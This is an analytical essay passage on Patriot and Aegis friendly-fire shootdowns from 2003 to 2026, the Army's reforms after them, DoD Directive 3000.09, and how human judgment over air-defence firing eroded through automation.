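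By this time some pilots had come to see Patriot as a threat. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an F-16 pilot who said Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad they now had one radar fewer. The missile that hit this radar came from the US Air Force, and the Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war.

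The damage also gives a rough idea of what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado risked by waiting. Anti-radiation missiles aim at the radar, which in the F-16 case stood some distance from the main battery. Losing the radar would have been serious, because a battery without one can't protect anybody from ballistic missiles, but the soldiers would not necessarily have died.

### False missiles before the F/A-18

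Before the invasion, soldiers in at least one Patriot battalion already knew that their screens could be wrong. *Blue On Blue*, a Dallas television report (Riggs, 2004), describes what a news team saw while living with the battalion in Kuwait. Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared on the radar as ballistic missiles, and more often the radar showed missiles where there was nothing. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the journalists that they had just nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

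An officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. But Raytheon's on-site trainer could not make the equipment reproduce the problem, so crews could not practise dealing with it. Riggs also cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the war, and that nobody had shared this with Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

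These Patriot crews had reason to doubt their equipment, but they had no quick and reliable way to tell a false missile from a real one. They also feared that Iraq would fire chemical warheads. They therefore could not safely ignore a missile symbol just because the last one had been wrong, which complicates the idea that they simply trusted the equipment.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired at anything. Hawley reports that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but a battery couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

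For a track that the software has labeled a ballistic missile, the combination works like this:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | Fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an operator still has to approve the shot after the launchers are made ready. In automatic mode, nothing else prevents a launch once they are ready. An order to ready the launchers can therefore amount to an order to fire, depending on a setting that the person giving it may not be looking at.

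On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident that they were tracking a missile.

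According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer wanted to prepare for an engagement, but either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had recently written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". He saw the attack coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art, but was killed.

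The safeguard worked much like the Fire Inhibit Switch on an Aegis ship, where the officer Scharre watched turned the key in order to fire. The Patriot procedure, which was less than two weeks old, added a human step to the launch, but the officer who took that step did not understand that it was the decision to fire.

### Where the accounts disagree

The official summary, as the Post reports it, describes the order differently. In that version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. But Riggs, like Hawley, describes an officer who ordered a battery to bring up its launchers, which "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch of two missiles. Riggs's report came out ten months before the summary. Riggs relied on unnamed sources and had left the battery before the shootdown, while Hawley later worked on the Army's review with access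 to its classified inquiries. Their accounts are probably right, because they agree on the mechanism and it explains how an officer could cause a launch without intending one. The summary may have described the order by its effect.

Accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Central Command said that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the aircraft. Ten years later he wrote instead that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The PAC-3 interceptor uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. By this account, the seeker detected White's F/A-18 near the false track, and the interceptor hit it.

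The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody could replay the engagement. The Defense Science Board also wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these incidents. Which explanation is right matters for prevention, because better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved White if the software misclassified his jet as a missile, but not necessarily if it was tracking a target that didn't exist.

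Accounts also differ over blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not say which ones. A spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre, for failing to abort the missile in flight. These statements can all be true, since commanders don't have to follow a board's recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved because the board had judged the evidence with hindsight. Aborting the missile also required somebody to realise that it was heading for an aircraft, and Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged one.

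### The battery that waited

White's companion was nearly shot down too. Riggs reports that the second F/A-18 first appeared on the screens as an unknown object, then suddenly as a ballistic missile. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, received orders to launch. Its officers waited to examine the track's flight data and did not fire.

Patriot crews could call up a page of more data on a track, which would show whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Echo Battery, which Riggs identifies as the one that fired on White, also had this page, but its missiles launched before anyone could check it. Echo's screen showed an impact point on the battery's own position. Alpha was further back and had more time.

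Alpha and Echo belonged to the same battalion and used the same equipment on the same night, which makes them useful to compare. Alpha's officers still had a moment after the order in which they could refuse to launch, while at Echo the launch followed the order before the crew could look. Alpha also had more time and less reason to feel threatened, so the difference in outcome can't be attributed to that moment alone. The comparison still suggests that people could catch this error if the procedure gave them a chance to look at the right number.

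The two shootdowns therefore call for different remedies. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, and needed better evidence and a reason to wait. On 2 April, an officer gave an order without realising that it was the final decision. Better evidence might have helped there too, but the officer first needed to know which mode the batteries were in. Requiring a human decision before each launch would not have changed the outcome in the Tornado case, because the crew did decide to fire. It might have saved White in the F/A-18 case, if the rule had required a decision to fire and not just any human action in the sequence.

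### Counting the mistakes

Hawley reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army took the 18 per cent share of friendly aircraft seriously enough to order a review. The sample is so small that one mistake fewer would have made the rate 10 per cent (1 of 10), and one more would have made it 25 per cent (3 of 12). A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even that interval is valid only if the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, and commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown.

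The 18 per cent figure measures how often a launch was a mistake, not the danger to a pilot. Patriot shot down roughly one coalition flight in 20,000. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) leads with a third figure, nine successful intercepts out of nine. All three are correct, but the 18 per cent is the most relevant for judging the decision to fire.

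The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, rounding down from about 4,600 (41,000 coalition sorties divided by nine missiles). It counted only the missiles that Patriot engaged. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said that crews had let another six go because of where they were going to land. Counting all 15 missiles lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1. The ratio is still rough, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery while others passed several.

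Suppose Patriot's software mistook one flight in 2,700 for a ballistic missile and recognised every real one:

- false missiles: 41,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 15
- real missiles: 15.

If the software mistook 15 friendly flights for missiles and correctly identified 15 real missiles, half of all missile symbols would be false, even though it would have handled more than 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. If it mistook one friendly flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false missiles and 15 real ones, so almost three in four symbols would be wrong. These error rates are invented, since nobody has published the real one. But an operator told that the software is 99.9 per cent accurate could easily conclude that a missile symbol is almost certainly right, when at that rate it is more likely to be wrong.

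A second battery can help a great deal, but only if its errors are independent of the first battery's. Suppose two batteries can see every flight and each mislabels one in 1,000 as a missile. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same flight about once in a million, or 0.04 times in the whole war, so two matching reports would be excellent evidence of a real missile. If the errors have the same cause, such as shared software or interference between radars, the second report adds nothing and all 41 false missiles remain. The soldiers on 2 April became more confident with each report, as if the reports were independent. But both batteries ran similar equipment and exchanged tracks through the same command centre, so their errors may have been related.

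Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so every symbol that appeared to show an Iraqi one was false, however rarely the software made mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado couldn't have known on the third day of the air campaign that Iraq would never fire one. But Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the coalition controlled the sky so completely that any aircraft in it was almost by definition American or British. Planners could have used that knowledge to require more evidence before a crew fired in self-defence.

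The calculation also leaves out tracks that had no aircraft behind them. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks, which would far outnumber the real missiles. If this is roughly right, crews rejected nearly all of them or waited until they disappeared, so human judgment was still preventing many launches. The day after White's death, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the officers would have let it through.

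## What was changed after 2003, and did it last?

The Air Force responded first. Patriot units serve under Air Force control in wartime, and until April 2003 they could fire in self-defence without asking permission. Hawley writes that the Air Force took that authority away after a Patriot shot down Nathan White's F/A-18. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority approved that specific shot. The order may not have reached every unit at once, because Riggs describes a battery that still had authority to fire the next day.

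The new rule gave the decision to someone who was supposed to know where friendly aircraft were flying, which neither crew had known well enough. This protected aircraft but was hardly workable against ballistic missiles. Crews had less than half a minute against the Scuds of 1991, and a call to the Air Force could easily have taken all of that time. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

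This was one of the few times in Patriot's history that someone with authority explicitly stated who would decide to fire. The decision lasted at least until 2017, when Hawley reported that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot. It probably helped that the change needed only an order, while the other remedies needed money, new software and years of training.

### "Undisciplined automation"

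In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked in an email, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, studied the question in a project called Patriot Vigilance.

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted them to explain how air defence had reached the point where the two launches were almost inevitable, not to reconstruct the launches again.

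The team's explanation begins with "undisciplined automation", which Hawley defines as automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Engineers start with the tasks that a computer can do, such as tracking objects and matching launchers to targets. The operators get whatever is left, including noticing when the computer has misclassified something. They get this job as a by-product of choices about the machine, not because people are good at it, and nobody checks whether a person can do it.

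The team thought the known misclassification errors, routine drills and inexperienced crews had made the problem worse, along with what the Army's own inquiries called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Vane had started with the operators' lack of vigilance, but the team traced most of the trouble to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

This account convincingly explains why such errors were likely, but it is harder to test as a causal explanation. The team built it afterwards from two cases and included so many of the Army's choices that almost any finding would have fitted. "Almost inevitable" is also too strong, since Alpha Battery's officers waited on the night White died.

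The team briefed Vane in October 2004 and made two main recommendations. The first was that the Army rethink the operators' role so that soldiers, not the automated system, made the final decision to fire. Hawley added that uncritically accepting the computer's recommendation would not count as making that decision. The second was that the Army develop more expert crews. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

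A month later the Defense Science Board published similar advice. In an extract that Hawley quotes, the board recommended moving Patriot towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and away from a fully automated one. It also recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

Hawley presents the Board's advice as support for his team's own, and the two clearly agreed on training. They differed somewhat on control, because the Board wanted a person in the loop, while Hawley's team was trying to improve supervisory control. The Tornado case shows why putting a person in the loop also required better training. That crew was already in the loop and approved the launch, but had not learned to recognise a false alarm.

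### Testing the new software

The Army put many of its remedies into a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6. It also tried reorganising the crew. Until then, two people in a van had run each battery's engagements, an arrangement described as "no longer viable" in a passage Hawley quotes. A new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters would take over the firing decision, with more people and a fuller picture of the airspace, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

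A larger team might notice more but take longer to act. The Army therefore had to show that the new centre made better decisions and made them in time. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, whereas the British account gives about a minute. Several people might be able to discuss a decision in a minute, but probably not in ten seconds.

The test unit trained from autumn 2005 through the summer of 2006. Hawley's team, which was evaluating the soldiers' side of the test, saw the unit complete its training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. The conditions that lead to such mistakes, including lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and broken network links, were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley gives no counts, so it is unclear whether the new software had reduced the error rate.

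Even with counts, it would have been hard to say, because when a poorly trained crew makes mistakes with new software, the fault may lie with the crew, the software or both. Hawley says test planners tend to rewrite events so that an unprepared crew can get through them, and saw a great deal of this in this test. Such rewriting makes the results look better than they should. The test is therefore good evidence that soldiers and equipment together were still unreliable, but poor evidence about the software alone.

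The Army's independent evaluators concluded that the new software version demanded more of operators than Army training standards provided. But the people who wanted to field it put what Hawley calls "enormous pressure" on the reviewers to approve it and address the problems later. The formal request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with operators and training.

Part of the reason was bureaucratic. When a test revealed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan before the Army would release the system, and the evaluators monitored whether the manager carried it out. For a fault in training, such as a crew's inability to tell when the radar was wrong, the evaluators could notify the commands responsible for training but judged that they had no authority to demand a plan. The Army even classified soldiers' performance as a support issue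 rather than part of system performance.

This explanation for why the lessons of 2003 faded is more specific than complacency. An official could agree with every finding and still have no procedure for acting on half of them. Hawley reported some progress, including a trial of new training methods in one battalion, but called it a tentative first step.

### What was still wrong in 2017

Ten years later, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions and brought incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors now encouraged operators to question the system's classifications and showed them how.

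This change addresses the third of Bode and Watts's conditions, the capacity to question the machine's choice. Teaching operators to look at the page of flight data that Alpha Battery's officers checked in 2003 takes little effort and could prevent the same mistake.

But a crew also needs enough experience to understand what it finds. Hawley wrote that the Army had mostly added new material to old courses without substantially lengthening training, and that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something new, which is when a human check matters most.

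By 2017 Hawley had also become more pessimistic about whether good design and training could make people effective supervisors, which was the assumption behind the 2004 study. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He listed air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among the organisations that do manage dangerous work reliably. Their crews stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. He did not think Patriot units met that standard.

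These are one expert's observations, and they include no error rates or training hours. Hawley had argued for decades that training should be better, so it is not surprising that he found it inadequate. But he also credits the Army with real changes, and his account of later tests matches what his team saw in 2006.

### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued its first general policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it. The Pentagon revised the policy in January 2023, and Scharre (2023) published the new text in *NOTEWORTHY* with notes on what had changed.

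The central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording, which American diplomats had relied on in negotiations at the United Nations. The rule does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each shot.

There is a good argument for leaving that open. A Phalanx gun has about five seconds to hit a missile, while a crew watching an unidentified aircraft may have several minutes, so a fixed rule would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But almost any arrangement can be called appropriate. The rule also applies to design, so a weapon can comply by allowing its operators to exercise judgment, even if they never do. The phrase "appropriate levels" is as open to abuse as the older requirement for "positive human control"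 that Hawley complained about.

The directive is stricter about procedure. A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

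Some weapons don't need this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many missiles at once. The exemption applies only when the targets are objects, not people.

Suppose the Army proposed Patriot as a new weapon under the 2023 text:

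1. Can it select and attack targets by itself? Yes, in automatic mode, so it can't avoid the review as a merely semi-autonomous weapon. Scharre notes that the revision made this clear for systems with several modes, and gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of such systems.
2. Would an operator supervise it? Yes, at least formally.
3. Would it defend a base with people in it against fast or massed missiles? Yes, if the Army intended automatic mode only for ballistic missiles.

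Patriot would therefore probably be exempt from the senior review as a defensive system. The exemption depends on what the armed forces intend to shoot at. In 2003 crews used automatic mode only for ballistic missiles and nobody intended to fire at White's jet, so the policy would probably have exempted the mode that killed him.

The 2023 revision also requires a new review when a previously approved weapon changes substantially, for instance in its algorithms, mission or targets. The 1988 upgrade that gave Patriot its first defence against ballistic missiles was that kind of change. But the rule applies only to weapons that needed senior approval originally. If Patriot was exempt both before and after the upgrade, the rule would not have required a review.

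Other parts of the directive do apply to exempt weapons. The controls must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. That rule addresses the error of 2 April 2003, when an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that the system would then fire. The armed forces must also test weapons realistically and set up training for them. The 2012 directive said these measures had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended. In 2023 the Pentagon softened "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

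### A late decision or a rubber stamp?

The first version of the directive came 21 years after crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds, and nine years after the shootdowns. By then the armed forces had relied on automatic defences for decades, and the directive exempted those weapons from its strictest procedure. For them, it looks much more like approval of existing practice than a new decision.

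The exemption can be called a decision because the Pentagon put it in writing when it could have left the practice unwritten. The directive names the circumstances in which a supervised weapon may select its own targets, and it excludes attacks on people from the exemption. A deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version of the directive. Anyone who disagrees with the exemption can now dispute a written text and complain to a specific office, which nobody could do when Patriot crews drifted into routine use of automatic mode.

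But the exemption only waives senior approval for such weapons. It depends on an operator supervising them, and the Patriot studies had found that operators often could not do this effectively. Taking those studies seriously would have meant requiring evidence, as a condition of the exemption, that a normally trained crew could catch the system's known errors. The directive contains general requirements for testing and training, but the exemption has no such condition.

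In 2023 the Pentagon explicitly changed its rules to go beyond existing practice. The 2012 text had exempted a supervised weapon only if it was in the same place as the people it defended, who could then shut it down by hand. The revision removed this condition for networked defences. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, and did not limit this exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks. Scharre points out that the armed forces could now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval.

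Under the revision, officials are also supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Earlier policy had no such record. This should make it less likely that a weapon is treated as exempt because nobody checked. But the record doesn't cover how the weapon is used after fielding. It would still be correct if, years later, a unit started leaving an approved automatic mode on for weeks or cut the training of the people watching it.

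### USS *Gettysburg*

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other narrowly missed a second jet. The ship had targeted a third but did not fire on it. A year later the Navy released its investigation, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos: How the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) describes in detail.

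The causes were mostly familiar ones:

| Type of cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equipment | IFF had failed repeatedly, and the data link between ships and aircraft was unreliable and had been down for about three hours that evening |
| Training | The cruiser and the carrier had spent almost 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and one officer complained that they had trained as a group for only two days |
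| Planning | The air defence plan lacked full approval, and not every unit received it |
| Crew | People on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the captain's team could not correct the captain's picture of events |

The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre and did not know that IFF was faulty. The jets appeared on its screens as "unknown", even though several other indications should have shown they were friendly.

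Not knowing about the IFF fault mattered a great deal. A missile never answers an IFF challenge. To take an invented figure, suppose one friendly aircraft in 50 also fails to answer when the equipment works. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it is strong evidence. But if the ship's own equipment can't receive answers, every friendly aircraft seems silent too, and silence isn't evidence of a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows about the fault can judge how much weight to give the word "unknown".

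The Air Force Times account does not mention the computer choosing to fire or which Aegis setting the crew was using, so the case should not count as an example of automatic fire. It is better evidence about people who rely on what a machine shows them. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and IFF were working, together with distractions on watch. That resembles the Tornado case, in which a crew took a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile. In both cases, more training in operating the controls would not have helped much, but a simple way to warn the crew that IFF might be unreliable could have.

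The Navy's short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the equipment, or that commanders had sent ships into combat with an identification system they knew kept failing. The causes it lists are compatible with an equipment failure, because a crew that had trained more with the carrier's aircraft might have doubted what the screen showed.

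People also had a chance to intervene after the launch. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to abort or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then it was too late for the first jet, but such an order could have protected the third. The crew targeted by the second missile remembered watching the missile's motor burn out before it passed a plane's length or two behind them and exploded in the water. The Washington Times writes that this missile "deactivated before impact", which may not mean that somebody aborted it.

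The *Gettysburg* case shows that a fault the Defense Science Board had complained about in 2004, unreliable IFF that nobody made sure to fix, could still contribute to a shootdown twenty years later. It can't show that the Army's reforms failed, because *Gettysburg* belonged to the Navy and did not use Patriot. The inquiry's many redactions make it hard to tell what the Navy has changed since. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and training. A fault report and a training report can each look tolerable to the person who receives it, so somebody has to read them together.

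### Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members survived. The incident may not belong in Patriot's record, although Kuwait operates Patriot batteries and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that one of them was responsible.

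Until an inquiry names the weapon, the 2026 friendly fire incident in Kuwait, which involved three American F-15s, is not evidence about Patriot or automatic fire. The American military's statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which three unnamed people said that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had fired. TWZ, a military news site, could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. A pilot's misidentification of another jet would raise different questions from an error by a missile battery's software.

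### "Incorrect targeting"

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later the military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft in a preliminary explanation, and a full investigation was under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

The wording reflected a new policy that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced the same day. The department would stop using the term "friendly fire" and instead use "Incorrect Targeting" for "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units", according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

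This definition is reasonably clear and arguably useful. It refers to engagements, not losses, so a shot that misses should count. *Gettysburg* destroyed one friendly aircraft but engaged two, and the second engagement is just as informative about how the crew identified its targets. The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 would count too. By contrast, according to Valduga (2026), *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, the Congressional Research Service's tally for the Iran war counts aircraft destroyed, so Kuwait appears as three losses, where a count of incidents would record one.

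The name is less helpful. It suggests that somebody aimed at the wrong thing, but the officer who readied the launchers on 2 April 2003 did not mean to fire at all. In ordinary English, "incorrect targeting" could also include hitting a school or a hospital, which Parnell's definition leaves out. The phrase also drops the fact that the victims were on the same side, which is why these events are worth counting separately.

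Counting friendly-fire engagements has had practical effects before, since Patriot's rate in 2003 prompted the Patriot Vigilance study. Anyone calculating such a rate across several decades must now search for "fratricide" (the Army's usual term in 2003), "friendly fire" and "incorrect targeting", and check that the counts cover the same kind of event.

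## Where did control erode without anyone deciding it should?

Once somebody has defined friendly fire, anyone with the records can count it. Losses of human judgment are harder to count, because they may do no visible harm for years and the people who cause them are usually busy with another problem. Judgment about firing moved at least eight times between 1905 and 2003:

| Transition | Judgment that moved | Who acted | What they thought they were settling | Was the loss recorded? | How it came to light |
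|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director firing, 1905–16 | Where to aim and when to fire | Naval boards and gunnery officers | How to make shells land together | Yes | Openly, at the time |
| T-6 anti-aircraft director, about 1930 | What an enemy pilot will do next | Sperry's engineers | How to calculate where to point the guns | Only as a design assumption | The engineers knew; a historian explained it later |
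| Navy's data system takes over the firing key, 1960 | A second group's own view of the target | A project officer and the board that equipped new ships | How to save weight, space and seconds | No | Only in hindsight, from a history of the project |
| Aegis doctrine statements, 1983 onwards | Whether a given kind of track is hostile | Captains and their officers | What to fire at when there is no time to discuss it | Yes, in written rules | Openly, to the crew |
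| Patriot's missile defence upgrades, 1988–91 | Whether a track is a missile, and whether to fire at it | The Army's project office and Raytheon | How to stop Scuds | The upgrades, but not the change in the crew's job | Hawley's warnings, then the 2003 shootdowns |
| Automatic mode becomes routine, 1991–2003 | When automatic fire is worth the risk | Commanders and crews | Possibly nothing; they kept what had worked | No public record | The 2003 shootdowns |
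| Less training and experience, after 1991 | Whether the computer is wrong | Army trainers and personnel managers | How to staff and train units | The cuts, but not their effect | Inquiries after 2003 |
| Launchers on standby, 2003 | The final decision to fire | Commanders in Iraq | How to get a second look before firing | Apparently not | Nathan White's death, within two weeks |

Director firing and the Aegis rules were explicit decisions. People with authority knew which judgment they were moving and wrote it down. Only the routine use of automatic mode looks like drift. In the other five cases, judgment moved as a side effect of a decision about something else.

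"Creeping autonomy" means growth in what a system does without human judgment, through steps that nobody approved as such a change. In these five cases, the people taking those steps were focused on weight, Scuds or staffing. They solved real problems, often with a deadline and a budget, and nobody had asked them what would happen to the operator's judgment. The phrase is slightly misleading here because it suggests that people gradually stopped paying attention.

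The tally is partly arbitrary. Someone could split the missile upgrades into two rows or add the staffing change aboard *Vincennes*, and a classified order could show that the one case of drift was an explicit decision. The table is good evidence that side effects happened repeatedly, but it can't be used to calculate a rate.

### How side effects add up

Patriot shows nearly all the patterns that recur in the table, beginning with a new mission for an old system. Hawley wrote in 2007 that when Patriot began to be used against ballistic missiles, the Army's procedures, tests, training and staffing did not keep up with the change in the crew's job.

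Patriot's software also relied on assumptions made for other settings. According to the engineer Hawley spoke to, its automatic logic came from a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The system classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile using criteria that covered such missiles from all over the world. In a paper on friendly fire, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) call these criteria "too generic" and add that the rules of engagement were too weak to stop the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft.

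Faster targets left people less time. Bode and Watts think human control over air defences began to weaken with supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles. In 1957 Duncan Sandys, Britain's defence minister, proposed gradually replacing fighters with ground-based missiles to protect the country's nuclear deterrent. The plan would have removed a check on mistakes, because a fighter pilot can sometimes look at an aircraft before shooting and a missile crew usually can't.

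The Army trained people less as the machine did more. Crews practised routines until they were good at them, which convinced them they were ready for combat. Hawley calls this "experiosclerosis", a word he borrows from the researchers Klein and Pierce.

Crews also extended their trust in Patriot from one task to another. It had earned its reputation by firing at Scuds, and soldiers then relied on it to tell missiles from aircraft. Gadsden and Outteridge, who drew on the British inquiry, write that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley found almost the same words in the American inquiries, so this description of the culture doesn't depend on Hawley alone.

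Finally, the official standard for human control was so loose that a person's presence could satisfy it. According to Hawley, the requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on how the Army developed or used its air defences. Britain's standard could be just as loose. In 2014 Lord Astor told Parliament that even for defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun "a human is required to authorise weapons release" (quoted in Bode and Watts). A Phalanx in automatic mode fires by itself, so the statement holds there only if switching that mode on counts as authorising every shot that follows. A standard this loose lets people keep exercising judgment but doesn't require anyone to check that they do.

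Organizations sometimes resist these pressures. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration abandoned a new automated system for air traffic control after spending more than $3.5 billion on it. Hawley attributes this to tests that raised doubts about the system's reliability and to controllers' reluctance to accept it. Unlike many Patriot soldiers, who had only ever worked with an automated system, the controllers already knew how to do the job that the new system would change, which probably helped them see its flaws.

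### The study of 28 systems

Patriot might be an exception. Bode and Watts studied a wider set of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had used. Eleven were short-range "close-in" weapons, eleven defended larger areas, and six defended against ballistic missiles. Watts and Bode's separately published *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) describes each system's automated functions and how upgrades changed them. Where possible, it also lists how fast each system responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough signs of how much room the system leaves for human judgment.

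In automatic mode, five of the close-in weapons, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, according to published sources. The Russian S-400, which has a longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. The designers of an Indian missile defence system have said that it may need a person only to abort an interception.

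The machine can act in six seconds, but a crew may have longer if it is using manual mode or has been expecting the target for several minutes. An operator supervising the automatic mode may have only those six seconds to step in. If the operator takes two seconds to notice that a launch is coming and two more to reach the switch (invented figures), two seconds remain for thinking.

Bode and Watts infer an unspoken norm from the catalogue and five shootdowns. They argue that states, by building and using these systems, have come to treat a very small role for the operator as appropriate without debating whether it is. Bode later extended the argument to software that helps commanders choose targets and to loitering munitions, drones that circle an area and crash into a target.

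Some of the best evidence that the norm exists comes from people who oppose autonomous weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that systems like Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". But the norm isn't entirely unspoken. The campaigners explained that these systems work within tight limits, aim at munitions and not people, and let a human override them. The Pentagon had also put its exemption for supervised defences in writing in 2012.

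The study's main weakness is its sources. Bode and Watts worked from manufacturers' marketing, government statements, think-tank reports and the press, and they describe their entries as indicative, not definite. They left out one Russian missile defence system because they could find almost nothing about its automation. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, as it was in the Tornado inquiry. Manufacturers also change their descriptions. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having an autonomous mode, but after a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that the drone had attacked people autonomously in Libya, the company said that an operator fully performed the drone's missions.

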